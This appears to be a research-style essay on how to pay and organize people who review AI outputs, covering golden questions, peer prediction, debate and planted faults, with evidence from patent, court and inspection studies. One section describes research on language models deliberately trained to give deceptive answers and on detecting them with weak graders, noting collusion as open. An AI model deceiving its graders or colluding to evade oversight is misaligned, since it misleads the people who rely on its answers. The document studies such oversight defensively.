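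But raters can change how careful they are. Suppose the bonus requires 86 percent of the repeated choices to match, which is what someone who reads 80 percent of comparisons carefully would score on average. The chances of missing the bonus are roughly:

| Answers inspected | Rater reads 90% carefully | Rater reads 85% carefully |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 19% |
| 1,000 | almost zero | 1% |

Relaxing from 90 to 85 percent raises the rater's risk of losing the bonus by 14 points with 100 inspected answers, but by only about 1 point with 1,000, so the rater then has a good reason to relax. A more accurate test lets a rater work safely at a level closer to the pass mark. If the developer raises the mark, the rater will settle just above the new one, where some risk of failing through bad luck remains.

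Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that, for large $n$, the gap between a bonus contract and the ideal one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. If pay is proportional to the share of answers that pass, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and no other contract can shrink it faster. Proportional pay has no threshold that lets raters relax, because each additional careful judgment raises expected pay by the same amount.

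| Goal, starting from 100 inspected answers | Proportional pay | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the gap | 200 | about 320 |
| Cut the gap to a tenth | 1,000 | about 5,400 |

These rates show how quickly each contract improves, but not which is better with 20 inspected answers. They suggest that a company paying a bonus shouldn't expect much from inspecting several times as many answers, and should consider switching to proportional pay first.

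A company also has to weigh the benefit of more checks against their cost. Suppose the rater in the $400 example would want an extra $70 a week to accept the risk of a single check. With proportional pay, $n$ checks reduce that to about $70/n$. If each repeated comparison costs the company 25 cents, the total cost of the extra pay and the checks is lowest at about 17 checks a week. If an expert does each check for $5, and the checks are equally informative, the total is lowest at about 4.

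These numbers are far below the 110 checks needed to judge one rater reliably. Pay proportional to scores can reward care correctly on average, even if one week's score is misleading. A company that dismisses people based on their scores needs much stronger evidence.

The models also assume that raters know exactly what they have to achieve, but most people in the union's survey did not know this. People who don't know the pass mark can't aim to do just enough to pass, but they also can't tell how much more they would earn by taking a little more care.

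### Golden questions

A *golden question* is a task with a known answer, hidden among ordinary tasks to test the rater. It avoids the main weakness of the self-consistency check, because a rater who is consistently wrong will fail.

Hidden tests can also make careless raters much more likely to be caught. In the earlier example, the penalty had to reach about $667 to make careful review worthwhile, because missed faults were so rarely discovered. Suppose instead that 5 percent of items are golden questions with a planted fault. A rater who approves everything unread will be caught on one item in twenty, so a penalty of about $67 is enough, even if nobody checks the ordinary items. The developer also needs some golden questions without faults, or raters could pass by rejecting everything.

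Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that golden questions should have clear answers and look like the other tasks. If careful people split evenly on a question, a wrong answer doesn't show that a rater was careless. If raters can recognize the golden questions, they can read those carefully and skim the rest. The developer also needs at least a few dozen golden questions, because raters can share the answers to a small set. With two golden questions that each offer two choices, a rater who clicks at random has a 25 percent chance of passing both.

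To find suitable questions cheaply, they run a trained reward model over the comparisons and pick those where it is most certain which answer people prefer. Among the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about, the model's choice matched the stored label more than 90 percent of the time on most of the six preference datasets they tested. They recommend that experts review the selected questions before use.

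### What 90 raters did

Liu, Cai and colleagues tried this with 90 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

For 45 people, the two golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction, such as one telling them to select Response 1 to receive the bonus. Surveys often use such instructions to check whether people are paying attention. The table shows how accurate people were on the seven remaining questions.

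| Type of golden question | People who got both right | People who missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed the golden questions did better on the rest, so the questions probably help identify careful raters. The evidence that ordinary-looking questions work better than instructions is weak. The two differences are only 4 points apart, less than a third of one question per person, and chance could easily produce that with groups this small.

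Liu, Cai and colleagues also suggest that the larger difference shows a stronger influence on behavior. That doesn't follow, because everyone could earn the same bonus. People who are careful anyway will tend to pass the golden questions and answer the others correctly, even if the bonus has no effect on them. To find out whether the bonus makes people more careful, the researchers would have to offer it to a random half of the people and compare the two halves on the ordinary questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Christopher Harris in which rewards based on golden questions did improve workers' accuracy, but it used human resources tasks.

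### Easy questions and hard faults

The seven ordinary questions in the Prolific test also had fairly clear answers, so the test can't show whether someone who passes an easy golden question will spend ten minutes looking for an error in a long legal answer.

Choosing golden questions by a reward model's certainty may make this problem worse. Reward models learn some of raters' shortcuts, so they may be most certain when the better answer is also longer and better formatted. A rater who always picks the longer answer would then pass all the golden questions. Expert review wouldn't prevent this, because the answers marked correct really are better. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but a developer could easily check how many of its golden questions the rule "choose the longer answer" gets right. If the rule gets 90 percent right, the questions are a poor test of whether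 raters read the answers.

One solution is to plant the fault, as OpenAI's contractors did when they inserted subtle bugs into code (described in the last section). A developer could take a good answer, add a polished paragraph that uses the wrong tax threshold, and pair it with the plain original. Anyone who checked the threshold would choose the original, but a rater who took the shortcut of judging by polish would choose the faulty version. Writing such questions takes experts' time, and raters need enough time to find the fault. Otherwise, the test will mostly penalize them for keeping to the time limit.

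Golden questions can also discourage guessing. Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou proposed a payment rule in which each correct answer to a golden question multiplies the bonus, a skipped one leaves it unchanged, and a wrong one reduces it to zero. If the multiplier is 4/3, a rater who is 70 percent sure does better to skip, because answering would leave 93 percent of the bonus on average. A rater who is 80 percent sure does better to answer. This gives raters a reason to admit what they don't know, but losing the whole bonus over one honest mistake might put off people who need the money.

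### Paying for informative agreement

Many tasks, such as judging whether a story is moving, have no known answer and no fault to plant. *Peer prediction* methods instead pay each person according to how their reports relate to other people's. Paying for simple agreement can reward guessing the majority view, as shown earlier, so newer methods pay only for agreement beyond chance.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes a version by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh. Two raters each judge several items, at least one of which they share. Each rater earns a point if they agree on the shared item. Each loses a point if their verdict on another item matches the other rater's verdict on a different one, since such a match can only come from general habits.

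Suppose two careful raters both approve an answer 40 percent of the time, both reject it 30 percent of the time, and disagree in the other 30 percent. They agree on 70 percent of shared items. Each approves 55 percent of answers overall, so their verdicts on unrelated items match $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 50.5$ percent of the time. If a point is worth $1, the two payment rules give:

| What both raters do | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Pay for agreement alone | Pay after subtracting chance |
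|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and report honestly | 70% | 50.5% | $0.70 | $0.195 |
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | $1.00 | $0 |
| Click at random | 50% | 50% | $0.50 | $0 |
| Approve only long answers (half are long) | 100% | 50% | $1.00 | $0.50 |

When raters are paid simply for agreeing with each other, they earn the most by approving everything. Game theorists call this an *uninformative equilibrium* because the reports contain no information about the answers, yet no rater can earn more by changing their own behavior while the others keep approving. Paying only for agreement beyond what chance would produce makes honest reading more profitable than approving everything.

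The uninformative equilibrium is still possible. If one rater reads carefully while the other approves everything, their verdicts match 55 percent of the time, whether they rate the same item or different ones. Because the rates are the same, the careful rater earns nothing for the extra work and has no financial reason to keep reading. Honest raters earn more as a group, but they first have to believe that their colleagues are reading.

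The last row is more worrying for AI ratings. Two raters who judge only by length earn more than twice as much as two who read the answers, because length varies between answers and both raters can see it. Shnayder and colleagues mention the general problem of people coordinating on an unintended signal. They cite a proposal to check a random share of reports against the truth, which would help but would again require experts or golden questions.

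### What people did with peer prediction

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on how people respond to peer prediction. Around 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk played a game in which each player secretly received a candy from the same house, without knowing which of two houses it was. One house gave out mostly M&M's and the other mostly gummy bears, so a player's own candy was a clue to what the others had received. Players then reported which candy they had received, and they were free to lie.

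In one version, groups of three played 20 rounds, and each player's pay depended on their own report and one other player's:

| | Other player reports M&M's | Other player reports gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| You report M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| You report gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Each player would average $0.91 per round if everyone told the truth and $1.50 if everyone always reported M&M's. The actual bonus was the average over all rounds. By the end, players in about 46 percent of the groups were always reporting M&M's, and at most about 5 percent of groups had settled on telling the truth.

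Gao and colleagues then tried payment rules that made identical reports less attractive to groups of four. One rule paid only $0.15 when everyone gave the same report, compared with an average of $0.50 for honest reports. Players mostly stopped giving identical reports, but no group settled on telling the truth. The rules were also harder to understand, and many players may have just been experimenting.

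Among 411 people who played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, about two thirds told the truth every time. These players could see their candy without any effort, whereas a rater has to read two long answers before having anything honest to report, so the result doesn't show that flat pay makes raters careful. The flat-pay players also couldn't see other people's reports, so they had nothing to coordinate on. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategic reporting.

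The experiment shows that people can find an uninformative equilibrium without talking to each other, if they see what others reported. Raters who work alone and never see their colleagues' choices would find this harder. Shnayder and colleagues mention another experiment in which uninformative reports didn't seem to be a problem, perhaps because people had many answers to choose from. People who rate AI outputs often have only two, and length is easy to coordinate on.

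### Peer prediction for AI models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which they call the expert although it can be very weak, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without any help and then after seeing another model's answer. The second model's score is

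$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

where $A_s$ is the answer being scored and $A_t$ is the answer the expert tries to predict. If seeing $A_s$ raises the expert's estimate from 20 to 40 percent, the score is about 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 10 percent, the score is about −0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pair of models and adds up the scores.

Researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert model used in the scoring had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. Training on the direct verdicts of an AI grader with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

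Peer prediction was also better at detecting deception by much larger models. AI graders that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the grader. Peer prediction takes roughly two to three times as much computation as direct grading, which could be worthwhile for a developer that has no trusted grader as capable as the model it is testing.

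Only one of the four models that supplied answers in the training experiment was told to deceive, so the results don't show what happens when most of the models share a mistake. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed answer can still score well, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make. This is plausible in theory, but a weak expert may not be able to predict those mistakes. The theorems also assume that a deceptive model acts alone, and the paper leaves collusion largely to later research.

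The experiments also test for lying rather than laziness. A model's reward only has to make honest answers score better than dishonest ones, but a human rater's reward also has to make reading worth the effort. In the example above, subtracting chance agreement reduced the pay for honest work from 70 cents to less than 20. A company could multiply the payments to make up for this, but that would also multiply the reward for judging by length.

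## How can review be organized so that care is possible?

Bonuses and hidden tests give raters a reason to read carefully, but a rater with five minutes for a fifteen-minute job can't do it properly. An organization can also change the work itself, including how long people get for each item, who checks their decisions and which items they examine. Most of the evidence comes from studies of patent examiners, judges and inspectors. Applying it to people who review AI outputs is an inference, except where a study tested such reviewers directly.

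### Paying for more time

Patent examiners grant weaker patents when they have fewer hours, but giving them more hours could still be a poor use of money. In 2001 the legal scholar Mark Lemley argued that the US Patent Office was "rationally ignorant". Few patents lead to a lawsuit or a license, so he thought it cheaper for courts to examine those few closely than for the office to do the same for every application.

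Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced Lemley's guesses with estimates. They used the differences between pay grades to predict what would happen if the office doubled every examiner's hours. They estimated 27 percent fewer patents and 44 percent lower litigation costs, whereas Lemley had assumed 10 percent for each.

| Effect of doubling examiners' hours | Estimate per year |
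|---|---|
| Extra personnel expenses | $660 million |
| Savings on federal lawsuits | $491 million |
| Savings on challenges before the Patent Office's own tribunal | $112 million |
| Savings on applicants' legal fees | $301 million |

The savings total $904 million, well above the cost of the extra hours. But a third of them are legal fees, on the assumption that better examination means fewer rounds of argument with the applicant. Elsewhere in the same analysis, Frakes and Wasserman call this saving possible and conservatively set it to zero. Without it, the savings are $603 million, less than the extra hours would cost. The case for doubling the hours then depends on harms they didn't put a price on, such as higher prices and blocked competitors. Those harms are real, so more time is probably worthwhile, but the published totals aren't enough to show that it is.

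Extra review time looks more worthwhile where mistakes are expensive. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that spending 50 percent more time on secondary drug patents would cost about $20 million a year and save $32.2 million in lawsuits, or about $1.60 per dollar spent. Doubling the time for all patents would save about 76 cents per dollar in lawsuits and tribunal challenges, using the same 7 percent discount rate for future savings. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drug savings runs from $4.3 million to $46.5 million, so even for drug patents, lawsuit savings alone might not cover the cost of the extra time.

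Decisions on secondary drug patents improved when all examiners got two extra hours, so lack of time must have been part of the problem. One reader of the summary that Frakes and Wasserman (2018) posted online, apparently a patent litigator, argued that examiners lack skill rather than time. This reader claimed that in most cases a colleague could find better evidence against a patent in about ten minutes. Some examiners may well lack the skill, and more hours won't help them much.

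The Patent Office would also pay for the extra hours, but others would receive most of the savings. On a fixed budget, doubling the hours would roughly halve the number of applications it could decide. Its income depends on approvals, too. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017) reports that examining an application cost about $4,200 on average in 2016, while a large company paid an examination fee of only $1,600. The office made up much of the difference with fees on granted patents. Frakes and Wasserman propose charging the full cost of examination up front and abolishing the fee for issuing a patent, so the office wouldn't lose money by rejecting an application.

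A company that supplies AI ratings may have a similar problem if its client pays per finished label. Giving Google's raters back the 15 minutes they lost would cost about $3.75 per task at $15 an hour, or $375,000 for 100,000 tasks. The supplier would pay this, but the developer would get the better labels. Raters who earn a fixed fee per task would need a higher fee as well as a longer timer.

### Targets without a rush

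Chen and Nagarathinam end their study of Croatia's month-end rush with several proposals they did not test, including judging output over a rolling or quarterly period. A Croatian civil judge needs to complete about 14 standard cases a month, so being two cases behind looks serious at a monthly check but hardly matters against the 165 cases due over the previous twelve months.

Quarterly periods seem less promising, because they keep a deadline and let more work pile up before it. The Navy recruiters relaxed their standards at the end of a quarter. A court president could instead check the twelve-month total on unpredictable dates, so that judges would have no particular day to rush toward. But if the target is too high, judges would still hurry, only throughout the year.

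Chen and Nagarathinam also suggest giving more credit for difficult cases, as Croatia already does by type of case. The weights have to be accurate to help. Suppose a simple case earns 1 point and takes 4 hours, while a hard one earns 5 points and takes 30 hours to decide properly. A judge earns 0.25 points an hour on simple cases and 0.17 on hard ones, so the judge still has a reason to rush the hard ones. An organization that sets its weights by timing people who are already rushing will give hard cases too little credit, because it will record 20 hours for a case that needs 30.

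Their last proposal is to re-examine decisions made just before a deadline. Judges who knew that someone would recheck their decisions from the last two days of the month could rush on the day before those instead. It would be better to recheck some decisions from every part of the month, with a larger share from the end, and to hide the dates from the second reviewers. This would also show whether late rulings contain more mistakes or just attract more appeals, which the Croatian study does not establish.

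### A second review that changed nothing

For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits, had a team of full-time staff attorneys review a random 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct it before issuing the decision.

Decisions were selected for review at random, so comparing them with the rest measures the effect of review. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, using records of nearly 600,000 cases. Veterans appealed both groups about equally often, and the higher court sent both back about equally often. The estimates are precise, so the study is unlikely to have missed a substantial benefit from review.

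One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the review office. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the review was ineffective "likely by design". The Board used the review to calculate the accuracy rate it reported to Congress, which was between 91 and 95 percent. Every error the attorneys recorded lowered that rate, so the Board had a reason to define errors narrowly. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, the court sent back nearly three quarters of the decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error and veterans then appealed.

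That doesn't mean three quarters of all the Board's decisions were faulty, because veterans presumably appeal the ones they have the best chance of overturning. But a review that finds errors in only 5 to 9 percent of drafts can improve at most 9 percent of them, even if judges fix every error. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the program's real use was to mollify Congress.

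The experiment can't show whether the program made all judges more careful, because any draft might be selected and the possibility of review could have encouraged care in both groups. High remand rates suggest any such effect was small. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) reports that over three later fiscal years, the court sent back about 80 percent of the Board decisions it reviewed, often because the explanation was inadequate. GAO couldn't verify the Board's accuracy rate for two of the four years it examined, because the Board had lost data.

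The Board has since written down how it calculates the rate, and judges now have ten days to respond to an error memo. The Board has refused to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, arguing that judges should be independent. GAO replied that such a study needn't force any judge to decide differently.

A second review can also make the first one worse. In a theoretical model by Hubert, unbiased trial judges can put less effort into getting cases right when their decisions can be appealed, because someone else may correct their mistakes. An engineer reviewing an AI-written change could be less careful for the same reason if they know that a colleague and an automated tool will also check it.

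### Inspectors who checked each other

Daniel Ho, who led the veterans' study, also ran a much more successful experiment with food safety inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle. Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food program, randomly assigned half the inspectors to spend one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. Each pair took turns leading inspections, and both inspectors scored the restaurant independently.

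Inspectors who saw the same kitchen at the same time disagreed about major violations in 60 percent of these visits. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that this happened even when they agreed about the risks. The county then wrote clearer standards for the violations that caused the most disagreement and trained inspectors to use them.

Inspectors in the program detected 17 to 19 percent more violations, and their scores became more consistent. Ho and Elias told Stanford Lawyer that the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, which helps explain the greater consistency. More citations could mean more false alarms, but if the extra citations had been mostly careless, we would expect scores to become less consistent. The trial didn't measure whether fewer people got sick.

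Two people inspecting a restaurant together get through about half as much work as they would separately, so the program's one day a week in pairs used about 10 percent of each participant's capacity. The county considered this worthwhile and later extended peer review to all its inspectors, once every month or two.

We can't be sure why this worked when the veterans' program didn't, because the two programs differed in several ways. The inspectors scored each kitchen before discussing it, which made disagreements visible, and the county used those disagreements to fix unclear rules. The veterans' attorneys corrected individual drafts, and their findings counted against a number that the Board wanted to keep high.

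A later change in King County supports the idea that consequences matter. When the county began displaying ratings at restaurants, inspectors cited fewer critical violations. Independent contractors who checked the restaurants without reporting to the owners found no appreciable change in risky practices, so the inspectors had probably become more lenient. AI raters could become more lenient too if each low score leads to a dispute with the developer's engineers.

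A rating supplier could copy the peer review program quite easily. Two raters would judge the same 20 answers separately, compare their reasons, and report any instructions they had interpreted differently. The supplier should keep these sessions out of the raters' performance scores, or the raters will have a reason to agree on their judgments in advance.

### What do reviewers learn from being overruled?

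Bhuller and Sigstad (2025), in *Feedback and Learning*, studied how Norwegian trial judges respond when a higher court reverses their sentences. Cases go to trial judges and appeal panels at random, and some panels reverse more often than others, so two judges who passed equally sound sentences may get different feedback by chance. After a reversal, judges became more or less likely to impose prison in later cases, in line with the direction of the reversal. They responded more when their prior views were weaker or the reversal was a stronger signal.

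So feedback does change what reviewers do. But the judges responded more than they should have according to *Bayes' rule*, the formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence. Say a judge is evenly split on whether prison is right for a certain offense, and panels overturn 40 percent of mistaken prison sentences and 20 percent of correct ones. After one reversal, the judge should be 67 percent confident that prison was a mistake. A judge who becomes 80 percent confident has overreacted. (These numbers are invented, since the study's published summary gives no effect sizes.)

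The judges in this study were reacting partly to which panel they happened to get, so feedback can pass on a senior reviewer's quirks along with their knowledge. A rater who loses points once for accepting a long answer might start rejecting long answers in general. Suppliers could reduce this risk by reporting patterns across many items, such as "you missed six of the ten factual errors in long answers", and by having more than one expert provide the corrections.

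### Paying one side to find faults

A judge in an ordinary trial hears one lawyer attack a claim and another defend it, while a rater has to come up with the arguments for both sides alone. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argue in *Advocates* (1999) that if an organization can base pay only on the final decision, two people with opposite goals may search for evidence more thoroughly than one neutral person.

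Suppose a company is deciding whether to give an AI agent more permissions, reduce them or leave them alone. It will leave them alone unless the evidence points clearly one way. A search for reasons on either side is worth $10 of effort and has a 30 percent chance of finding something convincing.

A single investigator who gets a bonus only when the company changes the permissions has a 30 percent chance of earning it after one search. Searching for evidence on the other side as well raises that chance only to 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 percent, because conflicting evidence leaves the permissions as they are. If two advocates search instead, each has a 21 percent chance of being paid, because an advocate is paid only when their own side wins.

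| | One investigator | Two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of earning the bonus | 42% | 21% each |
| Smallest bonus that makes both searches worthwhile | $83 | $48 each |
| Expected total pay | $35 | $20 |

The advocates' expected pay just covers their effort. If each search had a 50 percent chance of success, no bonus would persuade the single investigator to do the second search, because doing it wouldn't raise the chance of payment.

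Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their side, and a person paid for every fault they find may submit many trivial ones. A company could reduce trivial complaints by paying only for faults that would change whether it uses the output, and by letting the defender answer each complaint.

Researchers have tested opposed roles as a way to oversee AI, in a method called *debate*. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people argue for opposite answers to questions about a story. Human judges could read only the passages the debaters quoted. They chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after talking to a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong one.

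Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then used AI models as the debaters, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they saw only the question and the possible answers. This result is more encouraging than that of Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which evaluators heard a single model defend its own answer. The two experiments used different models, questions and time limits, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the second debater.

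Debate doesn't always help. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people one written argument for each answer, with no replies, and found no improvement in accuracy. The successful experiments also let judges see which quotations were genuine. Raters usually have no such guarantee, and they would need time to read two arguments as well as the answer. An experiment on workload should probably give one group of debate judges five minutes and another group fifteen, because a hurried judge may side with the more confident debater.

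### Planting faults when real ones are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

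This also happens to professionals. In 2013, Wolfe and other colleagues tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who missed more threats when threats were rare. After a block of images in which half the bags contained a threat and feedback was immediate, the screeners did better on rare threats than they had at the start.

Many airports use a permanent version of this. Software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the image was a test. AI oversight could use the same method. A supervisor gets almost no practice at noticing dangerous mistakes when an agent makes one only once in 500 actions, and most of the testers in Anthropic's study missed the dangerous command. Golden questions also contain known faults, but they mainly measure whether a rater is careful, while the main purpose of planting mistakes here would be to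 keep reviewers expecting to find something.

Part of the improvement comes from people becoming more willing to report a threat, so they also raise more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 changes include 2 real faults, and planting faults reduces the miss rate from 30 to 7 percent, as much as it did in the laboratory. Reviewers would catch about 0.46 more real faults. If they also wrongly rejected one more sound change in every hundred, they would make about 10 more false rejections. Planting faults would then be worthwhile only if a missed fault did more than about 22 times as much harm as a false rejection. That is likely for a command that deletes a customer's data, but not for a typo in a help page.

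The software also has to block or remove the planted fault if the reviewer approves it. If engineers always plant the same kinds of fault, reviewers will get better at finding those and may pay less attention to others.

### How many people should look at each item?

An organization with a fixed budget can have several people judge each item, or it can cover more items with one judge each. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated this choice using real ratings on subjective questions, such as whether a comment is toxic. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, then checked how reliably each combination distinguished two AI models.

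The usual one to five raters per item was often too few. The best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depended on the purpose. A developer who only wants to know how often a model matches the majority view should generally add items, while one who wants to capture the range of opinion needs more raters per item, often more than ten. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

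Korn and Welty studied honest disagreement, but extra raters help less when they rely on each other or take the same shortcut. Halberstam found a possible example in state high courts, where larger panels reversed lower courts more often than smaller ones did. The high courts reversed fewer than half of the rulings they reviewed. If they are right more often than not, most of those rulings must have been sound, and a more accurate panel should reverse fewer of them, so the larger panels may have been less accurate.

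If 30 of 100 rulings are faulty, a panel that is right 80 percent of the time will reverse 38 of them (24 faulty and 14 sound). A panel that is right 90 percent of the time will reverse 34. Halberstam takes the higher reversal rate of larger panels as a sign that they decide less well, perhaps because each judge contributes less. But courts with larger panels may choose different cases, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

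Who gets which item may matter more. In Hubert's model, unbiased judges make more errors when a court assigns cases at random than when they have some freedom to choose their cases. The same could be true of raters who know what they are good at, but overconfident raters would choose badly.

### Skim everything or read a sample?

Suppose a team has 40 hours a week to review 1,200 AI outputs. Forty of them contain an obvious fault and another 20 contain a hidden one. Skimming an output takes 2 minutes and catches half of the obvious faults and 5 percent of the hidden ones. Careful review takes 20 minutes and catches 95 percent of the obvious faults and 80 percent of the hidden ones. The team can identify 120 risky outputs, such as those about drug doses, that contain half of the faults.

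| How the team uses its 40 hours | Obvious faults caught (of 40) | Hidden faults caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Skim all 1,200 | 20 | 1 |
| Carefully review 120 at random | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Carefully review the 120 risky ones | 19 | 8 |
| Carefully review 90 risky ones and 30 of the others at random | 14.8 | 6.2 |

Skimming everything catches far more faults than reading a random sample, so it's a reasonable choice when most faults are obvious. But it makes quality look better than it is. A team that skimmed everything would find 21 faults and might conclude that under 2 percent of outputs were faulty, when the true figure is 5 percent. Reading a random sample would give roughly the right rate after a few weeks and show that a third of the faults were hidden.

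Sorting the outputs by risk before review makes the largest difference. Reviewing the risky ones carefully catches almost as many obvious faults as skimming everything, and eight times as many hidden ones. Under the plan in the last row, the team misses a few of those faults so that it can check whether the sorting works. Over ten weeks it would read 300 supposedly safe outputs and should find seven or eight faults. If it finds 30, it needs a better way to decide what is risky.

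The answer can be different when the labels will train a reward model. If careless choices are random, a developer needs about $1/\eta^2$ times as many labels when raters judge only a share $\eta$ of the comparisons carefully. Ten 2-minute labels take as long as one careful 20-minute label, so hurried labels provide more information for the same rater time if $\eta$ is above about 32 percent. But if hurried raters all choose the longer answer, more of their labels can make the reward model more confidently wrong. A developer can check for this by giving the same few hundred comparisons to hurried and unhurried raters and seeing whether the hurried raters' mistakes favor a particular kind of answer.
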